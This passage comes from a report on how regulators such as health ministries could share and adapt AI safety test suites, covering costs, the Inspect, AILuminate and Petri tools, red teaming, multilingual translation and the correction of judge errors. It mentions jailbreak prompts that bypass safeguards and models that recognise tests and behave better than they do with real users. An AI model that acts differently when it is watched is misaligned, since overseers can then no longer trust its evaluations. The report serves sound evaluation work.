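The clearest published price for building a test comes from cybersecurity. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, told Axios that someone had asked the company to make a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy knowledge of such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where governments also bid. The flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including programming.

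Test software is at the other extreme. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week, and that their shared harness reduced this to hours. Ten ministries that each wanted nine benchmarks could save most of 90 person-weeks. But the harness is already free, so they could save this time now without founding a shared testing body. F should therefore include only what a regulator can't already download.

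Adaptation is mostly human labour, and reliable cost figures for it are hard to find. Dias describes how researchers adapted a bias benchmark for India by checking the questions by hand, translating them into seven languages and having people verify the results, but she gives no cost. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that joint funding could pay for a secretariat and help members with few resources take part, but it gives no figure for the cost of coordination.

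### What ten countries would save

If n countries each build, adapt and run their own suite, they spend n(F + A + R) between them. If they share one suite, they spend F + S + n(A + R). The difference is the saving:

(n − 1)F − S

A and R cancel out because each country pays them either way. The countries save the cost of every suite they no longer have to build, minus the cost of working together.

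Suppose ten health ministries want a suite for medical chatbots. Only the running cost in this example rests on published prices.

| Cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| F, building the suite | $300,000 | Assumed |
| A, adapting it, per country | $60,000 | Assumed |
| R, running it on one product, per country | $6,400 | Ndzomga's total of about $800, times eight repetitions; API fees only |
| S, coordination | $150,000 | Assumed |

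The ten ministries would spend $3,664,000 working separately and $1,114,000 working together, a saving of $2,550,000, or about 70%. Each ministry's spending would fall from $366,400 to $111,400, equivalent to a fall from 18% to about 6% of India's $2 million allocation.

This assumes that all ten would otherwise have built a suite. A ministry that would have built nothing spends an extra $111,400 for a test it would not otherwise have had. For many middle-income countries this is the more realistic comparison, and the case for sharing depends on whether the test is worth the money.

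The formula also assumes that adaptation costs the same either way, which favours sharing. A ministry that built its own suite would write the questions in its own language from the start and might have nothing to adapt. In that case the saving is (n − 1)F − S − nA, or $1,950,000 in the example. The saving would fall to zero if adaptation cost $255,000 per country, 85% of the cost of building a suite from scratch.

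### When coordination cancels the gain

With the original formula, the ten ministries break even when coordination costs $2.7 million, nine times the cost of building the suite. The margin is wide only because the suite is expensive. If they shared something that cost $10,000 to build, such as a short set of standard questions, they would avoid $90,000 of duplicated work but spend $150,000 on coordination.

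Coordination can also become more expensive as more countries join. If every pair of countries had to settle its differences at a cost of $10,000, ten countries would have 45 pairs and pay $450,000. Sharing a $300,000 suite would still save them money, but sharing a $40,000 suite would cost them $90,000 more than building their own. A secretariat that dealt with each country once would avoid most of this growth, but it would have running costs. At $150,000 a year, it would cost $750,000 over five years, and the ten ministries would still save $1,950,000 by sharing the $300,000 suite if it needed no rebuilding in that time.

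Countries with a common language can share part of the adaptation too. Divide A into a language part, L, for translating and checking the questions, and a country part for matters such as emergency numbers and the medicines on sale. If the n countries fall into g language groups and each group translates once, the saving becomes:

(n − 1)F + (n − g)L − S

If $40,000 of the $60,000 is for language and the ten countries have three languages between them, they would pay for three translations instead of ten and save a further $280,000, for a total of $2,830,000. Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America are obvious candidates for sharing a translation, though patients in Mexico and Argentina describe symptoms in somewhat different words. A country where patients use several languages would have to pay for more than one translation, whatever its neighbours did.

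### Which tests to share

Sharing saves most when a test is expensive to build and needs little local change. The cybersecurity benchmark fits well because a flaw in a widely used program is the same in Nairobi and Jakarta. If ten countries each bought 20 flaws at $50,000 per flaw, they would spend $10 million, while a shared set would cost $1 million plus coordination. However, few of these countries would have bought any on their own, and each additional body that held the details would make a leak more likely.

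Questions about how patients describe chest pain are poor candidates for sharing, since a ministry might have to rewrite nearly all of them. It could still share the list of danger signs, the scoring rubric and the procedure for checking the automated judge, and pay local clinicians to write the questions.

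## Shared red-teaming and safety test suites

Health ministries that agree on a rubric and a list of danger signs still need software to apply them, which they can get for free. Britain's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a non-profit, develop Inspect, a test harness for language models. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, lists an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the code. Other suites come with their own questions and grades, but all leave the ministry some work, and the amount varies.

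### How a test runs in Inspect

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* manual, a test is a "task" made up of a dataset, a solver and a scorer, and each run produces a log.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A table of questions and expected answers | Test items |
| Solver | One item at a time | The chatbot's reply |
| Scorer | The reply and the expected answer | A grade for each reply and an average for the set |
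| Log | All of the above, with the settings | A file that other testers can read |

The dataset can be a spreadsheet with two columns. A doctor might write "dads chest tight since morning, arm hurts too, can he sleep it off" in the first column and "Must tell the user to get urgent care now." in the second. The doctors don't have to learn Inspect, because it reads CSV files, which any spreadsheet program can save.

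The simplest solver sends each question to the model and collects the reply. A more complex one can hold a conversation over several turns. The ministry would need the second kind to check whether the chatbot detects a danger sign that the patient first mentions in the fourth message.

Inspect connects to more than 20 model providers and to open-weight models on the tester's own computer. The health chatbot is a finished product with its own login, filters and link to the appointments system, so a programmer would probably have to write a connector for it. Testing only the language model underneath takes a single typed command, so a busy ministry might do no more than that. That test is less useful for a licensing decision than testing the chatbot itself because, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute warns, good scores for a model don't carry over to the product built on it.

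The scorer can compare texts, mark multiple-choice answers or use a model to grade answers. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, so the ministry should always name another model as the judge.

The log contains the questions, replies, grades and settings, and shows whether the run finished. For several large providers, it also stores each request's identification number, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* explains. If a company disputed a reply, the ministry could use this number to ask the provider about that exchange. When a doctor overrules the judge, Inspect keeps both the old and new grades, records the doctor's name and reason, and recalculates the average.

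This history records honest corrections but offers little protection against fraud, because anyone with the file can change it and save it again. A ministry that receives a log from a company should rerun some of the questions itself. It should be careful about using Inspect to restart an interrupted test from the company's log, because this runs code named in the log. The manual advises doing so only with logs from a trusted source.

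### What the free library provides

A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the Inspect manual. A London non-profit called Generality Labs maintains the library, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026). Most of the tests need half a gigabyte of free memory, though a few need 32 gigabytes, and 100 gigabytes of disk space should be enough for everything. A tester can download the data and copy it to a machine with no internet connection. A ministry could run most of the library on an ordinary laptop if someone on the staff can install Python packages and type commands.

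The library has two weaknesses. Its maintainers also list tests written by outsiders, and Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on these as "fairly minimal". Its funding has also been uncertain. The team then running the library asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, to keep it going while the team looked for other funding. A regulator that bases a decision on one of these tests should keep its own copy of the version it used.

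### Moonshot, AILuminate and Petri

Three other suites often come up in discussions of shared testing: Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation; AILuminate, from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers; and Petri, from the AI developer Anthropic.

| Suite | What it tests | Risk categories | Access | Languages | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Whatever the tester loads | No fixed list | Open source (MIT) | Any the tester writes in | Command line, some Python |
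| Moonshot | Models and applications | Five in IMDA's Starter Kit | Open source | Depends on the test | A web form for the Starter Kit |
| AILuminate | Harmful replies from general-purpose chatbots | 12 hazards | Half the prompts public, half private | English and French, with others in development | An application to MLCommons for the official test |
| Petri | Deception, flattery and help with harmful requests | Scores for each kind of behaviour | Open source | English instructions supplied | Command line, and time to read transcripts |

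Moonshot is the closest equivalent to Inspect. Both include many public benchmarks, handle errors and keep logs. Moonshot's advantage for a small ministry is the Starter Kit's simple web form, which a doctor could use without a programmer as long as the form could already connect to the chatbot.

AILuminate supplies the questions as well. They cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy, hate and specialised advice on subjects such as health. For each language, MLCommons has about 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. It keeps the official prompts private because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a model trained on the test prompts will score better than it should. This secrecy also means that a regulator can't run the official test alone.

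Each AILuminate test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it can't find failures that develop over a conversation. Another limitation is that most of the grades compare a product with a reference system. "Good" means a product gave between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful replies as the reference. If the reference gave harmful replies to 2% of prompts, a "Good" product could give them to anywhere between 1% and 3%. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, with harmful replies to less than 0.1% of prompts.

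Language coverage has grown slowly. In May 2025, MLCommons announced a partnership with Nasscom, India's technology trade association, to develop Hindi standards, according to Deccan Herald's *MLCommons partners with NASSCOM to bring global AI reliability benchmarks to India* (2025). MLCommons' benchmark page still lists Hindi as in development. The status of Chinese is unclear because MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists it as covered, but the benchmark page describes it as unfinished and offers results only in English and French.

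Several leading models now earn "Good" or "Very Good" on the ordinary safety test, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Testers call a benchmark saturated when it no longer separates the best models from one another. Saturation is a serious problem for anyone ranking models, but it matters less to a licensing authority, which would be happy for every product to pass, provided the questions are hard enough to make a pass meaningful. When testers used adversarial prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards, safety fell for every model they tried. MLCommons has a draft benchmark that measures this drop, so far only in English.

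Petri tests a model through long conversations rather than a fixed list of questions. A tester gives a short description of a situation to an "auditor" model, which plays the user and anyone else involved. A third model, the "judge", reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deceiving the user. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a round with 181 situations and two auditors, which produced 362 conversations for each model tested. Three judges scored every conversation, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model.

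Anthropic cautions that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute scores depend on how many of the test situations encourage bad behaviour, so a ministry couldn't use them as a pass mark. It could still use the method, with one model playing a confused or impatient patient over ten messages and another checking the tested model's advice.

Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would with real users, a problem that affects every suite. To reduce this, Anthropic rewrote Petri's situations to be more realistic and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes cut the rate at which its own Claude models mentioned a test in their written reasoning by a median of 47%. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the changes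 help with that. One drawback is that some models overlooked opportunities to misbehave because the more realistic situations hid them better.

The ministry would face a simpler version of this problem, because the company could easily spot hundreds of danger-sign questions in a row from one government account, even if the model did not detect the test. Sending some of the questions through ordinary patient accounts would make it harder for the company to give them special treatment.

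Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs in early May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said that independence from any AI developer would help others see the results as neutral. The same question of neutrality applies to AILuminate's new assurance programme, which MLCommons (2026) announced with backing from Google and Microsoft, both of which build models. Industry support doesn't make a test wrong, but a regulator should know who pays for it.

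### Red teaming with people

All these suites test mainly for failures that somebody has already imagined. Red teaming by subject specialists can find others. Mala Kumar of Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs such exercises, described the process at a February 2026 panel, recorded in Digital Watch Observatory's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026). The organisers recruit specialists in a field such as public health and ask them to probe a model from different directions using structured scenarios. The model's failures show which safeguards the product needs and what a benchmark should measure.

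Kumar thinks organisations should do this before they build a benchmark. She gave the example of a primary healthcare organisation in Nigeria that wanted one but couldn't say whether it was worried about invented facts in Yoruba, bias in Hausa or something else. Our ministry has at least named its risk, but it could still spend a day with nurses, pharmacists and a few patients, and add each failure they found to the dataset as a new row.

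Specialists may also disagree with how a general suite defines failure. Tarunima Prabhakar, whose organisation builds open tools to address online harms in India, told the same panel about a group that supports people with HIV. The group wanted its chatbot to discuss sexual health with adolescents, which developers usually train models to avoid. A standard safety test could easily count these intended conversations as failures.

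Government agencies often need standard benchmarks for compliance. Two red teams will try different things, so it would be unfair to refuse one company a licence because its red team was more inventive. Regulators could sensibly use red teaming to discover failures, then check every applicant for those failures with the same fixed test.

Humane Intelligence planned to release its red-teaming software under an open-source licence later in 2026, with support from Google's charitable arm. That would save others some programming, but they would still have to recruit nurses.

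### The Network's procedure, step by step

Much of the skill in testing is using the software properly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside testers who want to run existing automated tests, and based it on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency.

The first step is to decide why the test is needed, define what it should measure and justify the claim that it measures this. For the ministry, the justification is the hardest part. If a chatbot recognises a heart attack from a textbook description, that doesn't show it can understand what a frightened patient types.

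The tester then surveys the public benchmarks and reads some of their questions. For each benchmark, the tester writes down what it is supposed to measure and checks whether it is too easy or too hard, whether it has enough varied questions and whether the answers could have leaked. A human score for comparison helps, because without one nobody knows whether 10% is good or bad.

The next step is the protocol, which fixes the questions, how the tester asks them and how the answers are scored. The scoring has to be the same for every product. The wording of the questions can vary if the aim is to find the most a model can do, but a test for a licence should stay close to ordinary use. The Network also wants testers to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, since automation can lead them to test whatever is easy to score by machine. An automated grader can check for the words "urgent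 care" much more easily than it can check whether a worried parent would understand the reply.

Before the final test, the tester adjusts prompts and settings so that the result fairly reflects what the model can do, a step called capability elicitation. A common mistake is to make these adjustments on the same questions that produce the final score, which inflates the score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, 70–80% of the set for adjustments, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test.

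With 300 questions, this split would leave the ministry only 60 to 90 for the final score. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and the ministry has good reason to depart from them. It is testing a finished product, so it should adjust only its own rubric and judge, not the chatbot. It could do that on 50 extra questions and keep all 300 for the final test.

The tester then writes the code, numbering each version so that others can trace a result to the exact test that produced it, and tries a few questions before paying for the full run. The logs should cover both the chatbot and the judge, and label which runs were trials and which was final. Otherwise a company or ministry could run a test several times and report the result it liked best.

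The last step is to look for errors. Testers should read transcripts, especially of failures and odd replies, and report how uncertain their scores are. A model with internet access may have looked up the answers. A provider may be running a compressed or badly configured copy of the model, which testers can sometimes detect by comparing results from a small sample with those the developer published.

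This list is demanding for a ministry with two engineers. The Network acknowledges that poorly funded testers will have to choose among the steps, but does not say which to put first. The trial run is worth keeping because it costs almost nothing and can prevent an expensive mistake. Reading transcripts is also worth keeping, because a bug in the connector can produce an average that is wrong but plausible.

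### What 300 correct answers show

Suppose the ministry has followed these steps and asks the chatbot each of its 300 danger-sign questions once. The judge marks six replies as failures because they don't contain the word "hospital". The doctors overrule all six because each reply gave the emergency number. The log keeps both grades, and the final count is no failures in 300.

As before, this puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. With *n* independent questions and no failures, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. If the doctors had upheld one of the six failures, the bound would have been about 1.6%, or about 2.1% if they had upheld two.

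The 1% bound applies only to the whole set. If half the questions are in English and half in the national language, the bound for each language is 2%. The 300 questions cover forty danger signs, which leaves seven or eight for each. A chatbot could pass all of the questions on a sign and still miss that sign about a third of the time. Ready-made tests can have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* list includes a version of AgentBench, a test of AI agents, with only 26 items, so even a perfect score would leave a bound of about 11%.

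The questions also have to be independent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests building large datasets by creating variations of good examples. This takes little effort, but the variations don't all count as new evidence. If the ministry had made its 300 questions by rewording 30, and the chatbot tended to respond the same way to all versions of a question, the real bound could be nearly 10%.

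The judge adds another uncertainty, because the doctors checked the six failures but would never have seen a reply that the judge wrongly passed. If they also read a random 150 of the other replies and find nothing wrong, their reading supports an upper bound of only about 2%. The 1% figure depends on the judge having missed no failures in the rest.

This calculation doesn't cover adversarial users. The 300 questions represent patients who want help, whereas someone trying to read a stranger's appointments will choose whatever is most likely to work and keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, a program that made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For these users, the ministry needs to know how much effort it takes to cause a failure, which only red teaming can estimate. A red team that finds no failures in a week hasn't shown that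 the failure rate is below 1%, or any other bound, because its attempts weren't a random sample.

The bound also no longer holds once the system changes, even if the company only uploads new clinic documents. For the retest, the ministry can reuse the connector and rubric but needs questions the company hasn't seen. Sharing makes this harder, because a company tested by ten ministries on the same 300 questions could prepare for every test after the first. The ministries could copy MLCommons and publish one set for practice while keeping another private, but they would still need to replace the private set regularly.

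### Making the suites work together

Ten ministries can use different software, as long as each can run or use what the others produce. Questions are the easiest part to exchange, since most tools can read a spreadsheet. The solver and scorer are harder because they are usually code written for one harness. Some adapters exist, such as Inspect Harbor, an add-on that lets Inspect run tests from another framework, Harbor. But no single format for complete tests works across all four suites.

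Logs are further along. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect log* describes commands that show how an Inspect log is structured and convert the log to JSON, a text format that almost any program can read. Software from other groups, including an analysis tool from the research organisation Transluce, can already use these files.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, began a more ambitious project, Every Eval Ever, in February 2026 because test results were scattered across papers, leaderboards and logs in different formats. The project's common format records who produced a result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and how to read the score. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports automatic converters for three harnesses, Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness, but not for Moonshot. Contributors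 can leave fields blank, which brings in more results but makes some of them useless to a regulator, who would struggle to defend a failing score to a company without the settings used to produce it.

Differences in risk categories are a bigger obstacle than differences in file formats. The Starter Kit has five risks, AILuminate has 12 hazards and Petri scores kinds of behaviour, so a regulator has to work out which results bear on the same legal duty. Categories with similar names can cover different risks. AILuminate's privacy hazard concerns what a general chatbot writes in reply to a single prompt, but the ministry is worried that its chatbot will fetch another patient's record from a connected database. A good AILuminate grade wouldn't show whether it could do so. MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation are partners, and the foundation's testing framework is aligned with broader ones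 from the EU, the OECD and NIST. This helps a company show that it has covered the right principles, but it doesn't make scores on different suites equivalent.

Version numbers are already common, and Inspect Evals and AILuminate both number their releases. The Network recommends changing the first number when the design of a test changes, the second when someone adds to the test and the third when someone fixes a bug. To compare results, two ministries would also need to have used the same version of the judge, or to have checked each judge's ratings against doctors' ratings, since a stricter judge makes the same chatbot look worse.

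How to make reports comparable is the least settled part. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agreed in San Diego in December 2025 that templates help others repeat a test, and that a report should describe each test separately and make its main findings clear to non-specialists. They did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods, except for dangerous material and anything that would spoil a test. A formal standard on benchmarks and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, is in development, with MLCommons among the contributors.

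A template would have to allow for differences between products. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still considers comparing whole systems an unsolved problem, because their results depend so heavily on context. A 98% score for a chatbot that only books appointments is not better than 96% for one that advises on chest pain. For now, a ministry that wants others to use its results should publish the rubric, the pass mark and some retired questions with the score, so that they can judge whether the test would suit their patients.

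## Adapting shared tests to local languages

If the health ministry borrows a test suite written in English, translating the questions is the quickest way to use it for patients who write in another language. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have tried this in joint testing exercises. They have published three, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of models' safeguards in ten languages, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a test of agents in nine.

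| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | People and one automated judge | People and two automated judges |
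| Main result | Maths scores of 89.9% to 96.4% for the same model | Acceptable replies: 85.1% and 73.7% on average | Tasks passed: about 46% and 23% on average |

The agent exercise also had a part on hacking skills, which did not compare languages.

### What happened in the exercises

The pilot's most useful result concerns test settings, not language. Three institutes gave one model the same school maths problems and got scores more than five percentage points apart. After sharing their code and logs, they found they had set different limits on reply length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. A five-point gap between English and Kiswahili could therefore come entirely from differences in settings.

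The pilot's only multilingual benchmark tested knowledge and reasoning, not safety. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers included English worked examples in every prompt, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

The multilingual exercise tested safety with prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Most prompts came from AILuminate, from the Japanese dataset AnswerCarefully and from a set of jailbreak attempts. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts in all. Speakers of each language then labelled the replies. When a person's label differed from the automated judge's, the person's label counted, so the judge's mistakes do not affect the main results.

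Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10–15% of the English result. On privacy, though, English scored about 8% below the best other language with one model and about 14% below with the other. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time.

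An average would hide two problems in Kiswahili. The models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, as they also did in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The two models' results in Kiswahili also differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan regulator would need a score for the specific model used in a product.

Models failed in different ways in other languages. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. In Farsi, a model refused to reveal defence secrets but then recommended messaging apps such as Telegram for passing on such information. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, a model switched between Telugu and English and ended up discussing the actress Reese Witherspoon.

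The Telugu reply is hard to score on a refusal test because an incomprehensible answer rarely helps someone commit a crime. Vij and colleagues give a French example in which the model avoided a forbidden topic only because it had misinterpreted the question, and the reply counted as acceptable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) makes the general point that safety tests in languages that models handle less well often confuse safety with basic failures of grammar. The same weakness that raises a chatbot's score on a refusal test would lower it on the health ministry's danger-sign test, because a patient with chest pain who gets nonsense has not been told to seek urgent care. The ministry should record incomprehensible replies separately in both tests.

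Agents were harder to test. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and some looked harmless, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. The stronger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but one of the models showed no English advantage.

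These pass rates are a weaker measure of safety than they seem. Agents were often marked as failing when they couldn't operate a tool needed for a harmless task, and such breakdowns were common even in English. Translation caused more. The institutes had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks, and they sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. The health chatbot's appointment test could break in the same way. If the question asks for "Daktari Wanjiru" and the test database lists only "Dr Wanjiru", the chatbot may find nothing, and the tester may mistake the mismatch for poor Kiswahili.

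All these results come from small samples and mostly from single runs, and newer models may do better. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) explains that the agent exercise aimed to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The lessons about translation and scoring are likely to remain useful after the scores are out of date.

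### Adding caste to a bias test

The Bias Benchmark for QA, or BBQ, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks information. Suppose a question describes a Brahmin man and a Dalit man (from the top and bottom of the caste hierarchy) applying for a job in a kitchen, and asks which of them was dirty. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the Dalit man has used a stereotype. A second version adds the missing fact, for example that the Brahmin man had come straight from mending a drain, to check whether the model can then answer correctly.

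The original BBQ is built around American social categories such as race, religion and disability, so even a perfect Hindi translation would have no questions about caste.

*BharatBBQ* (2025) is an Indian version with 13 categories, including caste, region and combinations such as religion with gender. According to Dias, the researchers first went through the existing question templates by hand, removing some, changing others and writing new ones. They had people check that each template made sense in India, then translated the templates by machine into seven Indian languages and had human translators correct the results. They also had to develop new measures of bias before running any experiments.

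The order of these steps matters. If the researchers had translated first, they would have paid for seven translations of questions they later threw out, and no translator would have been responsible for noticing that the questions left out caste.

The finished benchmark has more than 49,000 questions in each of eight languages. When the researchers tested five families of open models, they found significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English. An English test with caste added would therefore have missed the part of the bias that appeared only in the Indian languages.

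A benchmark made for a whole country can still miss local differences. The Tamil and Assamese versions of BharatBBQ, a bias benchmark for India, use the same templates, although hateful stories about particular castes vary from state to state. Researchers also disagree about which categories to include. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a framework for testing models in Indian languages, describes a BharatBBQ module with 13 categories, the same number as the original, but it replaces sexual orientation and combined categories with tribal communities and urban or rural identity. A regulator who sees "BharatBBQ" in a company's report should ask which categories the test included.

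### Tattle's Hindi prompts

In 2024 MLCommons commissioned Tattle, an Indian civic technology organisation, to produce a pilot set of 2,000 Hindi prompts covering hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle gathered the prompts from people who knew these harms at first hand, rather than starting from an English set. Its *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes the process.

Tattle recruited 24 Hindi speakers, including journalists, social workers, fact-checkers and psychologists. Most belonged to or worked with groups that often face abuse. They met online in six workshops between 18 September and 15 October 2024. Tattle paid them for each workshop and set aside money for psychological support because the material was distressing.

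The group had to define each harm before writing prompts about it. For hate, Tattle began with a United Nations definition and added Indian targets and insults. Sex-related crimes were harder to define because the law did not match the experts' sense of the harm. Indian law does not make marital rape an offence, and it defines rape as something a man does to a woman. A test based strictly on the law would have left out marital rape and the rape of men. Tattle told the experts to include any act they thought was or should be a crime, and added acid attacks and caste "honour" killings to the list.

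If a licensing law refers to "unlawful" content, the regulator may have to keep a separate score for prompts about acts that are harmful but legal.

The experts wrote in Hindi script, Hindi spelled with Latin letters or English, whichever they preferred, and some sent prompts by WhatsApp. A translator then put all the prompts into Hindi script. Tattle's team checked whether each prompt fitted the definition and labelled the group it targeted and the kind of user it represented.

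The hate half of the project produced 1,001 prompts. Experts wrote 359 in full. Tattle's team wrote 223 from stereotypes that the experts described, and made another 419 by filling templates with different slurs and phrases. The templates were an easy way to reach a target of 1,000, but the prompts made from them, 42% of the set, add less to the test than independent prompts would.

Some of the experts' material could hardly have come from a translator. One expert brought up a false rumour on social media that B. R. Ambedkar had assaulted a woman. Ambedkar led the drafting of India's constitution and is a hero to many Dalits, and people spread the rumour to attack Dalits in general. A model without this context might treat a request to write about the rumour as an ordinary history question.

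*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), a study whose lead author worked on the project, says Tattle wanted to show why a benchmark needs more than machine translation or a lay understanding of the language. The project makes that case well, but it is less clear how far the method can be extended. Two dozen people produced prompts for two of AILuminate's 12 hazards in one variety of Hindi, and Tattle warns that the set does not represent all Hindi speakers.

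### What translation alone misses

Translation preserves a request's literal meaning but often loses the local details that make it dangerous. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) lists slang, religious and political references, local euphemisms and code-mixing (using two languages in one message) as examples. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) points out that people in the Global South often mix Hindi or Arabic with English, while developers design many safety filters in English and test them on widely used languages.

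Even a correct translation can be in the wrong style. The Canadian team that handled Farsi in the multilingual exercise used formal Farsi, which differs substantially from the informal language people may use with a chatbot. Tattle's conversion to Hindi script has a similar drawback, because it removed the Latin spelling that some of its experts had chosen.

Tests may also rely on laws and facts that don't hold in another country. The same Canadian team judged its Cantonese replies by Canadian law, and some prompts about copying protected works stopped making sense. One concerned T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model would have been wrong to refuse to help with it.

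Several groups now write prompts locally and then connect them to shared categories. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains prompts written in Kazakh and then translated into English, with a table that matches its 11 categories to those of three outside systems. The matches are only approximate, and one of the systems has no top-level category for crimes against children. Still, the table lets foreign testers use the results without requiring the Kazakh writers to write about other countries' risks.

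*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) does something similar for Bangladesh. One native speaker wrote 309 prompts based on court reports, human-rights records and other local sources, and AI agents generated 570 more. Over half of the 879 prompts refer to a specific incident. The prompts use words such as *hundi*, an informal way of moving money across borders, which launderers also use. A translated prompt about "money laundering" would test whether the model knows the crime but not whether it recognises the word a Bangladeshi user would type.

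These sets depend on very few people. The Farsi results in the joint exercise also came from a single evaluator, and three volunteers labelled the Bangladeshi material for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that combines text and images. One person's sense of what is offensive or dangerous can easily become the standard for a whole language.

Open contests reach more people. In 2026 Zindi and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, invited data scientists to make models misbehave in eight African languages. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts, of which 4,216 passed validation. About nine in ten attempts failed, so checking must have been a large part of the work. Data scientists are also not typical patients. Karya, an Indian organisation, instead pays ordinary users to write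 the questions and judge the replies, after interviewing civil-society groups about what a test should cover. This approach would suit the health ministry well, because clinicians could choose the danger signs and people from different districts could describe them.

### When the judge is worse in one language

A ministry with good test questions in two languages still has to grade the replies in both. If the automated judge makes more mistakes in one language than in the other, the less safe version of a chatbot can look safer.

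In the multilingual exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of replies) and Telugu (15.0%). Disagreement exceeded 5% in six languages, but Kiswahili was not one of them. In the agent exercise, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The rates were generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A judge that works on simple Kiswahili replies may therefore be unreliable on longer records of what an agent did. The weaker judge's results are not very surprising, since its developer claimed support only for English.

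The judges were mostly too lenient, though in Mandarin both were stricter than people. Their most common mistake in the multilingual exercise was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. This is one of the faults people found in Kiswahili. In Farsi, the judge recognised refusals only at the start of a reply, but Farsi speakers often consider it polite to explain before refusing.

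To correct for a judge's mistakes, a tester needs to know both its sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it marks as harmful) and its specificity (the share of acceptable replies it marks as acceptable). A disagreement rate combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show which way the judge errs. If 5% of replies are harmful and the judge accepts everything, it disagrees with people only 5% of the time but catches none of the harmful replies.

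The judge's count of bad replies mixes real failures that it caught with good replies that it wrongly marked down. If *t* is the true failure rate, then:

observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

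Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test distorts estimates of how many people have a disease, and it applies equally well to chatbot testing.

Here is an illustration with invented figures.

| | English | Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate according to the judge | 5% | 4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Corrected failure rate | 4.3% | 6.1% |

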